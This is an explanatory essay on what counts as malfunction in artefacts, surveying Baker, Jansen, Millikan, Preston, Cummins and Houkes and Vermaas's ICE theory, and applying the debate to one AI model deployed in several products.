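# What counts as malfunction in AI systems with multiple uses

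## What does it mean for an artefact to malfunction?

An artefact malfunctions when it fails to work as it is supposed to, as when a kettle will not heat water or a pistol jams. Calling something faulty therefore depends on an idea of what it is for. Nobody disputes what a kettle is for, but the question is harder for artificial intelligence (AI). A single AI model can translate letters, write computer programs and answer medical questions, and the company that built it may not have had any of those jobs specifically in mind. If the model does one of them badly and the others well, whether it is faulty depends on what it is supposed to do, and on who or what decides that.

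Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for malfunction by studying artefacts much simpler than AI systems. Artefacts are things people make on purpose and, in the narrower sense used here, to reach practical goals. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Lynne Rudder Baker (2009) gives the hammer, the telescope and the artificial hip as examples, and holds that anything with an intended function can malfunction. People can fail to reach their goals, so the idea of an object made to reach them includes the possibility of failure.

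### Function, effect and accidental use

A thing's function is what it is for, not everything it happens to do. *Functions From Regulation* (2004) gives the example of a stapler, whose function is to staple sheets of paper together. If it has staples in it and still will not staple, something is wrong with it. The stapler also clicks, but one that staples silently is not faulty. Regularly producing a result is not enough to make that result a function either. Clouds produce rain, as Röhl and Jansen (2014) remark in *Why functions are not special dispositions*, but it would be odd to call that their function.

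People also use "supposed to" for predictions. A dropped stone is supposed to fall, meaning that everyone expects it to. If it hovered, physicists would have to explain why, but the stone would not be defective. Röhl and Jansen use this case to argue against the philosopher Maarten Franssen's suggestion that the standard contained in a function is only a rational expectation. Their other example is wet firewood, which burns poorly. Campers call it bad wood only because they want a fire.

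Suppose someone props a door open with a telephone and the door swings shut. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) points out that it would be wrong to call the telephone a faulty doorstop, because it is only a telephone being used as one. A thing's proper function is the one it has as a member of its kind. A use is accidental if the designer did not intend it and common practice does not support it, and failure in an accidental use is not a malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts likewise reserves the word "malfunction" for failures of proper function. The proper function of a plate, for example, is to hold food, though people also stand flowerpots on plates.

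An accidental use can turn into a proper function without any change in the object's make-up. Spear, Ceusters and Smith (2016), in *Functions in Basic Formal Ontology*, imagine that a company makes a drug for one disease and the drug turns out to cure a second. On their view, the existing batches merely take on a role in curing the second disease. Later batches, which the company makes to cure the second disease, have that as their function, although the chemistry is the same. It would follow that only a pill from a later batch can malfunction by failing to cure the second disease.

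Toyoshima and Jansen (2025), in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, define malfunction more broadly. They allow that a pebble malfunctions as a paperweight when a strong gust carries off the paper, simply because someone meant to use it that way. This account takes the user's purpose seriously, but it also means that almost any object can malfunction if a user wants it to do something it fails to do. In the pebble's case, most people would instead blame the wind or the person who chose so light a pebble.

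### Types, tokens and single misses

A type is a design or kind, and a token is one particular copy of it. People usually judge a token by the standard of its type. A cheap dart gun often misses, but Floridi and colleagues do not count it as faulty if it hits as often as other guns of the same type. In *An artifact is to use*, Hughes (2009) defines malfunction as a token's inability to perform as well as normal tokens of its type. The word "normal" is essential because a broken dart gun would not count as malfunctioning if it were compared only with other broken ones.

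Accounts differ on whether an artefact malfunctions when its whole type is badly designed. If a ballpoint pen is designed so poorly that it hardly writes on most kinds of paper, each pen still does as well as one can expect of that design. Floridi and colleagues therefore put the fault in the design and decline to say that the individual pens malfunction, though they are also reluctant to say that the pens work properly. Baker, by contrast, lists defective design among the sources of malfunction, and her example is the Ford Pinto, a car whose petrol tank exploded on impact. Her other sources are badly chosen material (a key of soft metal), defective material (mortar with too much sand in it) and damage, as when something punctured the space shuttle Columbia during take-off. The disagreement is mostly about words in the case of pens, but it becomes serious for products whose copies are all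 exactly alike.

An artefact can fail at a task once without being incapable of it. Floridi and colleagues say that a sound anti-aircraft missile that misses its target functions properly but does not accomplish its task. A missile that cannot hit its target is faulty. Calling it faulty in this sense is a claim about what it would do in suitable situations, and a single miss is only weak evidence for that claim. The target must also be of the kind the missile was designed to hit. If engineers built it to bring down slow aircraft, its inability to catch a modern jet is not a fault.

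### Baker's definition

Baker offers a definition that she describes as a first attempt. In slightly different words, an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if it meets two conditions:

- (a) in that event the artefact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible;
- (b) the event takes place while a competent operator is trying to use the artefact for that function, in conditions for which its makers designed it.

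A car's brakes are a simple example. Their function is to slow the car, so if the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow down, the brakes have malfunctioned.

The requirement of physical possibility concerns machines that could never have worked. Inventors built perpetual motion machines for centuries, and all of them failed. An amulet meant to protect its owner and harm her enemies fails in the same way. Baker grants that these objects have intended functions but does not say that they malfunction. She contrasts them with a device that explodes after a few seconds because its designer overlooked the pressure of the gas inside. That device's mechanism did not operate as planned, whereas the mechanism of a perpetual motion machine may do everything its inventor planned and still fail because the plan could never have worked. Her view is open to dispute. According to Toyoshima and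 Jansen, M. A. Roberts treats functions that no object could perform as a severe case of malfunction, while they prefer to say that the amulet has no such function.

The definition requires a competent operator because a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old is not malfunctioning. The last requirement, about conditions, rules out cases like a car that will not start because its tank is empty, since nobody designs cars to run without fuel. Both requirements separate failures due to the artefact from those due to the user or the surroundings.

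Read literally, Baker's two conditions count some failures as malfunctions even when nothing is wrong with the artefact. If a skilled crew fires a sound missile in the right conditions and it misses, the miss is a malfunction, unless one describes the missile's function as hitting a certain share of its targets. The definition also excludes defects that have not yet caused a failure. If a car with a severed brake cable stands in a garage all winter, its brakes have not malfunctioned on this definition, because no driver has pressed the pedal, although any mechanic would say that something is already wrong with them.

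### Having a malfunction and malfunctioning

Ludger Jansen (2018), in *Functions, malfunctioning, and negative causation*, fills that gap by defining two notions where Baker has one. His definitions use the philosophical term "disposition", a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. Suppose an object's function is to perform some activity F in situations of type S. The object *has a malfunction* at a given time if it lacks the disposition to do F in S at that time and therefore would not do F in S. It *is malfunctioning* at a given time if it is in S at that time and does not do F.

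Toyoshima and Jansen illustrate the difference between having a malfunction and malfunctioning with a car whose spark plug is soaked in fuel. The car has a malfunction even if nobody wants to drive it, because it would not start if someone tried. It is malfunctioning only when someone turns the key and the engine doesn't start. A sound car chained to a massive block of concrete has no malfunction, even though it can't drive off, because nothing inside it has changed and no car has the function of driving while chained to concrete.

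Conversely, an artefact can be malfunctioning without having a malfunction. Taken literally, Jansen's second definition implies that a missile in good condition is malfunctioning at the moment it misses. This may sound strained, but it separates what happened on this occasion from the condition of the artefact, and people often need to know these separately. *Applying the functional abnormality ontology pattern to anatomical functions* makes a similar distinction in biomedical informatics, treating being "malfunctional" as a property of an organ and abnormal functioning as a process.

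### The puzzle of the broken thing

A lung destroyed by cancer can no longer supply the body with oxygen, but that is still its function, which is why a doctor calls it diseased rather than idle. Röhl and Jansen argue from this case that if a thing's function were simply its present ability to do something, the lung would lose its function when it lost the ability. It would then have nothing to fail at, so it would not be malfunctioning. By the same reasoning, nothing that broke down completely could be malfunctioning. They conclude that functions and dispositions must be different, since a malfunctioning thing has a function but lacks the matching disposition.

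They reach the same conclusion using the example of chopsticks. Two sticks in a wood may have the same shape and strength as a pair of chopsticks, and so the same abilities, without having the function of helping anyone eat.

Spear, Ceusters and Smith defend the opposite view, on which functions are dispositions with a certain kind of history. They easily handle the chopsticks example, since the sticks in the wood lack that history. They also point out that most breakdowns are partial. A failing heart still has a disposition to pump, but it pumps less well. This is a good answer for weak hearts and worn brakes. For total breakdown, they offer two options. We can say that a ruined lung lacks the function but, as a lung, is supposed to have it, or we can deny that it is still a lung, much as Aristotle held that an eye that cannot see is an eye in name only.

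Neither option reduces function to present ability. The first relies on what the lung is "supposed to" do, which its remaining abilities do not determine. Spear and his colleagues ground this in the lung's history, its kind and what is left of its structure. The second is awkward for artefacts, because a seized engine would no longer be an engine and a mechanic would have no engine to repair. In *A new logic of technical malfunction* (2013), Jespersen and Carrara call the reading on which a malfunctioning engine is an engine "subsective", and the reading on which it is not "privative". Baker accepts the subsective reading for a hammer whose maker foolishly gave it a rubber head. On her view, after the head has fallen apart on stone, the hammer still exists and still has its intended function, though it may never perform it again. She adds that no sharp line divides a broken hammer from something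 that is not a hammer.

Jansen admits that separating function from ability creates its own problem, because it is unclear how a function that is not a disposition can affect what happens in the world. Some separation still seems unavoidable, and those who attempt it look for the standard for malfunction in a thing's history, its design or its users' plans.

### One model in three products

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers together with a procedure for using them. In a language model, the procedure takes in text and gives a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again, repeating these steps to build a whole answer. The numbers come from training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the numbers so that the fragments that actually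 came next get higher probabilities. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains the model further on a smaller, more deliberate selection, such as good answers to medical questions. Fine-tuning is one form of "post-training", the general name for work on a model after its initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training.

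A system prompt is a set of written instructions that a company places ahead of whatever the user types, for example "You are a translator; reply only in French". It does not change the numbers that make up the model. Deployment is putting the model to work for some purpose, and the company that does so is the deployer. The user therefore interacts with an AI system, which consists of the model and its instructions, surrounding software, safeguards and interface.

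Suppose a developer trains one language model and sells access to it. One firm uses it to build a translation service, another a coding assistant, and a third an adviser that tells nurses what dose of a medicine to give. The three firms write different system prompts, but the model's weights are identical. The translations are good and the programs run, but the adviser tells a nurse to give a child ten times the correct dose. In the summary of their report, Bengio and colleagues describe similar unevenness in leading systems, calling their performance "jagged" because they still fail at some tasks that look simple.

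Something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what is faulty. If the developer offered the model only as a general aid for working with text, blaming the model for a wrong dose may be like blaming the telephone for the door. The third firm, however, built its adviser only to give doses, so the adviser has failed at its proper function even if the model inside it has not. A mechanic who suspects a starter motor can fit another one to check, but comparing the model with a normal token of its type doesn't help, because a fresh copy contains exactly the same numbers.

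Baker's conditions raise further doubts. The nurse may have typed the child's weight in pounds where the adviser expected kilograms, or the drug may have gone on sale after the developer gathered the training text. Because the software often chooses among likely fragments of text partly at random, the same question may get the right dose nine times and the wrong one the tenth, which makes it difficult to tell an occasional error from an inability to answer correctly.

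Jansen wrote his definition of malfunction for material objects. If it also applies to software, and the model really cannot work out doses for this drug, then the adviser had a malfunction in his sense for months before any nurse asked about the drug. The translation service runs on the same numbers and cannot work out the doses either, but this is not a malfunction, because nobody built it to give doses.

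## Can a thing's history settle what it is supposed to do?

The most obvious difference between a pair of chopsticks and two matching sticks in a wood is how they came about. On an etiological account (the word comes from the Greek for "cause"), a thing's function is the effect that historically explains why it exists or why people or nature kept reproducing its kind. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, calls this the most widely accepted approach to function, though he thinks it deeply flawed. Philosophers developed the approach mainly for animal organs, which seem to have functions although nobody designed them.

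### Wright's formula

Larry Wright set the pattern in a 1973 article which, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, reoriented the whole debate. Wright's formula has two parts. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- (a) X is there because it does Z;
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Pumping blood and making a thumping noise are both consequences of the heart's being there, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Part (a) therefore separates a function from a side effect, such as the thump of a heart or the click of a stapler.

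It is odd to explain a thing by its own effects. Justin Garson raises this puzzle about zebras' stripes, which biologists explain by saying that stripes deter biting flies. The explanation works because the stripes that deterred flies in the past are not the same stripes whose presence is being explained. Earlier zebras' stripes kept flies off, so those zebras left more offspring, and the offspring inherited stripes.

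As Ruth Millikan points out in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Wright denied that "because X does Z" in his formula reduces to "because things like X have done Z in the past". If a heart cannot pump, its pumping cannot explain why it is there, so on a literal reading it has no function to fail at and cannot malfunction.

The formula also counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a laboratory hose and passes out before he can fix it. The leak persists because it knocked him out, and his passing out is a consequence of the leak. The case fits the formula, but nobody would say the leak's function is to knock him out.

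### Reproduction and selection

Millikan avoids both problems by requiring a history of reproduction. She first set out her theory in a book of 1984, where the full definition takes up two chapters. In the rough summary she gave later, a thing A has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- A is a reproduction of earlier things that actually did F, partly thanks to the features that A has copied from them, and A exists because they did F;
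- A is the product of something that itself has the function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing things like A.

She calls the second sort of function "derived". The leak in the hose meets neither condition, since it is not a copy of earlier leaks that knocked people out.

Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends a narrower theory for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Critics had objected that William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, so the word "function" could hardly refer to natural selection. Neander replied that she was analysing what biologists now mean by the word. Millikan was not trying to capture what anyone means by it. She compared her definition to the statement that water is H₂O, which was true long before anyone had heard of hydrogen.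 The dispute matters little for malfunction, because both philosophers appeal to the same history.

If an animal's heart cannot pump, pumping is still its proper function. The hearts of the animal's ancestors pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and pass on the genes from which hearts grow. This heart grew from copies of those genes, so it exists partly because earlier hearts pumped. That history is enough to make pumping its function, whether or not this heart can pump. The lung destroyed by cancer keeps its function for the same reason.

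Millikan thinks that accounts without history go wrong at this point. They tend to treat a defective thing as one that resembles working things, but driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. The standard also can't be whatever most members of the kind do, because a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs though most never do. These cases are awkward for Hughes's comparison with normal tokens, unless "normal" already has a historical meaning.

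History also helps to fix the conditions in which a thing ought to work. A desk lamp that gives no light under water is not malfunctioning. For a mouse, the relevant conditions are the ones in which earlier mice lived when their behaviour helped them survive. Baker could appeal to the conditions an artefact's makers had in mind, but a mouse has no makers. Average conditions don't work either. Millikan remarks that if normal meant average and someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the main thing the remaining mouse would be disposed to do "under normal conditions" would be to explode. In later work she came to think malfunction in the strict sense is rare, since most things that fail do so because conditions are abnormal.

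### From hearts to spoons

This reasoning doesn't depend on genes. Several philosophers have extended it to selection within a single lifetime, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon recount in *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (2023). Trial and error strengthens some habits and extinguishes others, and the developing brain keeps some connections between cells and discards the rest. Whether training a language model is such a process is a further question. People's choices about what to make and buy might also count as selection.

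In *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998), Beth Preston argued that a theory covering both biological traits and artefacts, such as wings and spoons, needs two notions of function. A thing's proper function comes from a history of reproduction, much as in Millikan's account. Its system function is what it currently does as part of a larger system, whatever its history. When someone uses a spoon to prise the lid off a tin, prising is the spoon's system function for the moment, but not its proper function.

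Many people help select which spoon designs get copied. A silversmith makes another spoon with a bowl and a handle because earlier ones carried food to the mouth well enough for customers to want more. The smith doesn't have to think about this and may only be following a master's pattern. Customers also do some of the selecting when they refuse to buy a leaky or clumsy design. No single person decides what spoons are for, and one eccentric owner cannot change it.

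Spoons have nevertheless acquired new functions. According to Boston University's report of a talk on their history, Europeans since the Middle Ages engraved their initials on a personal spoon, which they used all their lives and rarely shared. In Tudor England it became common to give newly christened babies "apostle spoons", silver spoons with small figures of Jesus's apostles on the handles.

Suppose the first godparent to give a spoon at a christening bought an ordinary one. Being a christening gift was only a system function of that spoon, because the success of spoons as christening gifts had played no part in why a smith made it. Smiths then began making spoons with apostles on them, and kept making them because the earlier ones had pleased godparents. Being a christening gift was now part of the reason new apostle spoons existed, so it was one of their proper functions. This meant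 that a spoon could be defective in a new way. If its apostle snaps off, it is defective as a gift, even though a child can still eat with it.

The drug that turned out to cure a second disease gained its new function in the same way, but there may be no identifiable first batch of spoons made for christenings. Some smiths may have made apostle spoons with christenings in mind long before most did, and some customers surely bought them just to eat with.

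A new use that nobody copies has no such effect. The Science Museum's *transforming the everyday* shows a makeshift key that an inmate of the Brighton County Borough Asylum secretly cut from a stolen canteen spoon. The museum does not know whether the escape attempt succeeded. Even if the key worked, the spoons still in the canteen did not acquire the function of being made into keys, because nobody made more spoons as a result.

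Things can also lose their functions. Ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, yet nobody thinks an ostrich's wings are defective because they cannot lift it off the ground. Capraru treats this as a serious problem for etiological theories, since flight is still among the causes of the wing. A common amendment counts only the effects that explain why a trait has persisted recently. Under this amendment, if smiths had long been making apostle spoons solely for display, a bowl too shallow for soup would no longer be a fault. The results are sensible, but "recently" does not specify an exact period, and either standard might apply to a spoon made during the change.

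### The first of its kind

People test prototypes to find out what is wrong with them, so a thing can malfunction even if it is the first of its kind. This means that an account that bases function only on a history of reproduction can't be right as it stands. The first can opener was not a copy of earlier can openers, so on that account it had no function, and jamming on its first tin would not have counted as a failure.

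The same problem arises in nature, where a useful mutation has no history of selection when it first appears. García-Valdecasas and Deacon ask whether it would become functional only in the next generation. Millikan accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, the thing in its chest would not have the function of pumping blood, and nothing in its body could be defective. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. Her view is tolerable for such accidents because they do not happen, but it is harder to accept for prototypes, which are common and whose makers know what they are for.

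For artefacts Millikan therefore relies on derived functions. She holds that human intentions have a proper function, which is to bring about what people intend. If an inventor intends to open cans and builds a device to do it, the device inherits that function from the intention. It can be a can opener that doesn't work even if it uses a new principle, resembles no earlier can opener and never opens a can. She mentions the train brake that Christopher Robin made with "a string sort of thing", which he says is a very good brake but hasn't worked yet. She observes that the joke is in the words "very good", since a device that has never worked can still be a brake.

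This answers the objection, but the can opener's standard now comes from what its inventor meant to make. Millikan can still call the account historical, because she traces the function of intentions back to evolution and learning. Anyone who doubts that part of her theory will conclude that design is a separate source of function.

Preston accepted that a novel prototype has no proper function until people start to reproduce it, a consequence that Millikan avoids. The prototype can still have a system function from the outset. Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, who define functions through the plans of designers and users, objected to theories like hers on the grounds that an adequate theory must be able to explain what an innovative artefact is for. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that theories based on intentions fail another of their requirements, which is to separate a thing's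 proper functions from its accidental ones. She has a point, since people can intend almost anything, as with the pebble that someone wants to use as a paperweight. But on her own view there is no standard that a failed prototype has failed to meet, which is a serious weakness in a theory of artefacts.

### Copied for what it never did

A device that never worked presents the reverse difficulty, because it may have a long history of reproduction. The Science Museum has stones, animal teeth and a tooth-like cluster of hazelnuts that people used against toothache. Suppose that craftsmen copied such a charm for generations and it never cured anyone. Under Millikan's first condition, the charm's function must be something earlier charms actually did, so it cannot be curing toothache. It must instead be an effect that kept people making the charms, perhaps comforting the sufferer or earning money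 for the seller. If the function is comfort, a charm that soothes its owner without curing the toothache is not malfunctioning.

Her second condition seems to lead to the opposite conclusion. If the craftsman sincerely intends each charm to cure toothache, the charm arguably derives that function from his intention, and it always fails to perform it. Preston later called such functions "phantom functions". Another example is the useless amulet, about which Baker disagrees with Toyoshima and Jansen.

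One could amend the first condition so that a charm has the function of curing toothache if people copied it because they *believed* earlier ones had cured toothache. That would match how most people talk about quack remedies. But the standard would then come from what people thought about the charms, whereas the historical account was attractive because it relied on what things had really done. Both verdicts are useful in practice, since the comfort explains why the charms survived, and patients who paid for a cure still did not get one.

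### Davies's argument against selected malfunction

Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that the historical account cannot account for malfunctions, even though its defenders recommend it for that purpose. His argument concerns which things belong to the kind that selection favoured. Among the peppered moths around Manchester, for example, selection favoured dark colouring, not wing colouring in general. Before 1850 about 99 per cent of the moths had light wings, which made them hard for birds to see against lichen-covered trees. Industrial soot then killed the lichen and blackened the trunks, and by the end of the century about 99 per cent had dark wings.

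Davies argues that selected-function accounts face a dilemma over which variants of a trait belong to the same functional kind. If the kind includes every variant, whether or not it helped, the account assigns functions to things that should not have them. A pale moth on a sooty trunk would have malfunctioning wings, even though its wings are normal and only their colour puts it at a disadvantage. If the kind includes only variants with the property that brought success, a heart without that property falls outside the kind, so it has no selected function and cannot malfunction. Davies welcomes this result because he thinks a scientific view of nature should do without the concept of malfunction.

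Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument covers fewer cases than Davies supposes. A heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed did have the successful property, so it belonged to the kind. Davies needs it to stop belonging when it stops pumping, but he gives no reason why it should. His argument therefore applies only to things that were defective from the start. Maarten Franssen questions an earlier step in the argument. He points out that selection can favour a type because its tokens did well on average, even if some of them failed.

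To account for defects present from birth, Sullivan-Bissett proposes two conditions for an organ to belong to a kind such as *heart*. It must have one of a range of physical structures, and it must descend in the right way from organs that had such a structure, could pump, and were selected because they pumped. The range includes some structures that don't work. She suggests defining the range by how the organ developed. The activity of its genes must be close enough to that of its successful ancestors to count as a "reasonable attempt" at a heart.

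Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, which affects about one person in 100,000. Mutations in a single gene, TBX5, deform the arms or hands and cause heart defects, most commonly in the wall between the heart's left and right sides. Most of the heart still develops in the usual way, so under her conditions it counts as a malfunctioning heart, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not count as a heart.

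This meets Davies's challenge, but it means admitting that descent alone does not decide what belongs to a kind. It also leaves open how far development can stray before the result is just a lump rather than a member of the kind. Holt-Oram hearts are not a very hard case, since they still pump, only less well. The boundary is usually easier to draw for manufactured things, because drawings, moulds and assembly lines take the place of genes. A kettle that leaves the factory with its heating element disconnected has never boiled water. It is still a kettle, though a faulty one, because it came off the same line as kettles that do boil water, and the factory keeps the line running because they do.

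### Several functions at once

The historical account allows a thing to have more than one proper function. If smiths kept making apostle spoons both because they carried food and because they marked christenings, both effects help explain why later spoons exist, so both are proper functions. Each function has its own standard, so a hole in the bowl is a fault in the spoon as a utensil, while a missing apostle is a fault in it as a christening gift.

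It may be hard to tell which effects belong on the list. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that selection gives no way to tell a proper function from an incidental one. A defender can reply that an effect counts only if it helped cause the copying, which excludes the heart's thumping. But an artefact's effects often occur together. Boston University's report suggests that using an apostle spoon reminded its owner that God nourishes the body. It may be impossible to find out whether the reminder helped sell spoons to Tudor customers or merely came with a gift they would have bought anyway.

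Even a complete list of functions would not show which one matters most. Ranking them by how much each contributed to the copying would measure what sold the thing. If people chose a certain kettle mainly for its looks, looking handsome would become its chief function, and the kettle would count as mostly sound even if it could not boil water. An owner who wants tea will rank the faults differently, based on what they want the kettle for now.

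## Can present capacities, design or use plans settle what a thing is supposed to do?

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) based his theory of function on what things can do now. He argued that scientists mention functions to explain how a system manages to do something, and that a thing's function explains why it is there only if someone put it there on purpose. Suppose a stone fell when a building collapsed, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone's function is to show the time, but it is there because the building collapsed.

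### A part's contribution to a system

Philosophers usually call this theory the causal-role account. On this account, a part x of a system s has the function of doing F if and only if:

- x is able to do F in s;
- a correct and suitable analysis explains how s manages some larger task G partly by citing x's ability to do F.

On Cummins's account, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system carries oxygen, food and waste around the body. A function is always relative to the task being explained. Cummins illustrates this with an assembly line, where each worker or machine completes one step. A worker can do many things, but her function on the line is whatever helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill that contributes nothing to one of them may be her function in making another.

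The heart also contributes to the throbbing noise of the circulation, so making noise might seem to be one of its functions. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving only if the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's ability and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts explains much of what the whole can do. He admits that this is a matter of degree. The noise of the circulation is little more than the noises of its parts added together. His test also doesn't favour wanted results over unwanted ones. If an engineer gave an intricate analysis of how a car pollutes the air, contributing to that pollution would be one of the exhaust pipe's functions.

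### When the capacity is gone

Because the causal-role account requires that x be able to do F, it has trouble with broken things. Once a kettle's heating element burns out, heating water is, on this account, no longer its function. Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, illustrates the problem by comparing copying machines with soluble substances. If a substance doesn't dissolve when you put it in water, it isn't soluble. By the same reasoning, if you install a copying machine, follow the manual and get no copies, it isn't a copying machine, even though it may only have a paper jam. Nor does producing copies make something a copying machine, since almost any bureaucracy produces copies of documents as a by-product of its work.

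Cummins mentioned the difficulty in a footnote. He wrote that if we have a designer's intentions in mind, we may properly say that a thing's function is to prevent accidents even though it can't prevent them. He left intentions out of his theory because scientists often analyse things that have no designer, such as brains, or that may not do what people intended, such as social institutions and complex computers.

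Christopher Boorse accepts that a can opener that cannot open cans does not have, without qualification, the function of opening cans. It may still have an intended function, or the function typical of can openers. This view is consistent, but explaining what is wrong with the can opener then requires asking about intentions or about other can openers.

Spear, Ceusters and Smith's point that most breakdowns are partial is not enough, because a body needs a heart that pumps fast enough, and a weak heart can't do that. Some defenders of the causal-role approach therefore add that we must state the conditions under which a part is "able" to do something. With medicine, a failing heart may be able to pump as fast as the body needs, and the circulation then works because the heart does. On this view, a faulty heart is one that needs more help than a sound heart would. This deals well with parts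 that a doctor or mechanic can restore, but something other than a part's present abilities must still determine how much help it ought to need.

Other members of the type can supply such a standard. On Gualtiero Piccinini's view, the function of a broken token depends partly on what working tokens of its type do, so the burnt-out element is for heating water because other elements heat water. Hughes's definition of malfunction relies on a similar comparison, and Boorse compares an organ with what is typical for the organism's species, age and sex. Barandiaran (2025) objects in *Organizational accounts of malfunction* that a statistical standard counts a new trait as abnormal merely because it is rare, even if it benefits the organism. For artefacts, the comparison is most useful when there are many copies and most of them work. It does not help with a one-off machine, or when a manufacturing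 error disables every copy.

Preston held that only a thing's proper function sets a standard for it, not its present role in a system. Kroes disagrees, arguing that a tyre hung from a tree can be a good or bad swing, and that an orange crate can make a dangerous chair. People do make such judgements, but the standard comes from what someone wants in a swing, so a tyre that makes a bad swing need not be a faulty tyre.

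### What a living system needs

In an organism, the standard for what a part should do may come from the organism itself. Organisational accounts begin with the fact that a living body must constantly maintain and rebuild itself to survive. On these accounts, a part's function is to do what the other parts need from it to keep the body alive. The heart ought to pump because the brain and kidneys would soon fail without blood, and the heart would fail with them. In their simplest form, however, these accounts cannot explain malfunction. Barandiaran points out that if the only distinction is between alive and dead, every part of a living body is functioning until the body dies.

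Saborido, Moreno and Mossio dealt with this by distinguishing the processes that keep the body going from the mechanisms that regulate them. When a person is in danger, for instance, the nervous system switches the body from rest to a state in which it can run. A coronary artery that cannot widen enough for the extra blood is malfunctioning, because it does not adjust to the change, even though it still serves the body at rest.

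Barandiaran considers this definition too narrow and needlessly complicated. It leaves out a narrowed artery that is slowly harming a body at rest, because the body has not changed state. It also leaves out a nervous system that does not react to danger, unless some higher mechanism regulates it. And when an artery doesn't widen, the definition cannot distinguish a fault in the artery from a fault in the signal.

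His alternative allows for degrees. A cell that feeds on its surroundings may be able to survive on its current food supply, may need a larger supply to survive, or may be beyond saving. For each state in which the cell needs more food, there is a smallest steady increase that would save it, and Barandiaran calls these required changes the "normative field". A mechanism that takes in food works properly if it raises the supply fast enough, but it may instead raise it too slowly, lower it or do nothing. This standard does not depend on the cell's ancestors or on how other cells behave, though Barandiaran grants that working it out in full for a real organism may not be feasible.

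An organ can be faulty even while the body gets what it needs. If one kidney is damaged, the other takes over its work and the blood stays clean. Barandiaran still counts the damaged kidney as faulty, because the extra load gradually scars the healthy one, which threatens the whole body.

A kettle does not keep itself in existence by boiling water, so none of this applies to it directly. Barandiaran therefore treats the functions of artefacts as coming from the people who design, use and repair them.

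### What the designer meant

Perhaps an artefact's function is what its designer intended it to do. Baker's definition of malfunction relies on a view of this kind. On this view, broken things and prototypes can both have functions, because the designer's intention exists before anyone copies the invention and remains after a machine breaks.

However, intention alone can't settle what a thing's function is. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, even if the designer is sincere. De Ridder concludes that a claim about function needs some evidence that a normal thing of that type can do the job.

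Established uses that no designer intended are a more serious problem. Marc Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of Post-it notes, whose inventor, Spencer Silver, was trying to develop a super-strong adhesive. If his original intention fixed their function, a note that peeled off cleanly would be defective. According to Houkes and Vermaas's *Technical Functions* (2010), Alexander Graham Bell developed the first telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. Engineers later adapted it for general communication, and some parents use theirs to listen to their sleeping children.

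One can answer that the firms that make Post-it notes and telephones today have their own intentions. This covers both examples but leaves open whose intentions count, and sometimes nobody has a suitable intention. Artiga holds that a totem pole has the function of strengthening a group's identity even if no member consciously intends it to. He takes the idea of such "latent" functions from the sociologist Robert Merton. A defender of designers' intentions could reply that the stronger identity is only a welcome effect of the pole rather than its function.

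### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas keep the designer's intention but tie it to a plan that other people can learn. A use plan is a series of considered actions, including handling objects, meant to achieve a goal. To make coffee, for example, you pour water into the machine, put ground coffee in the filter and switch the machine on. *Developing plans of use* describes the usual view of engineering, on which designers start from a required function and describe an object that can perform it. On the plan view, designers start from people's goals and work out actions that will achieve them. Parents who work out how to use a telephone as a baby monitor are designers in this broad sense. *Use plans* singles out effectiveness and efficiency as standards for judging a plan.

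*Technical Functions* sets four tests for a theory of artefacts. Such a theory should distinguish lasting proper functions from passing accidental ones, allow for malfunction, give new inventions the right functions, and require some support for the claim that a thing can do its job. Houkes and Vermaas thought that theories based purely on intentions, causal roles or evolution all fell short, so they combined elements of the three in the ICE theory, named after their initials.

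Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give a concise version. In slightly different words, a person is justified in ascribing to an object the function of doing F, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if:

- (I, intentional) the person believes that the object can do F, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because the object can do F;
- (C, causal-role) the person can justify these beliefs from the evidence;
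- (E, evolutionary) the person passed the plan on to others and told them of these beliefs, or received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

The evolutionary condition does not require anyone to copy the object. What people hand on is the plan.

Suppose Maria buys a machine that heats water and drips it through ground coffee. She believes that it can do this and that this capacity is part of why following the instructions will give her coffee, so she meets the intentional condition. The manual describes how the machine works, and a friend's machine of the same model makes good coffee, which is enough evidence for the causal-role condition. An engineer would normally have more evidence, such as scientific explanations and tests of prototypes. Maria meets the evolutionary condition because the instructions came from the manufacturer, along with its designers' assurance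 that the machine works this way. She may therefore ascribe to the machine the function of brewing coffee. The machine also hums, but she cannot ascribe humming to it as a function on this basis, because the plan for making coffee does not depend on it.

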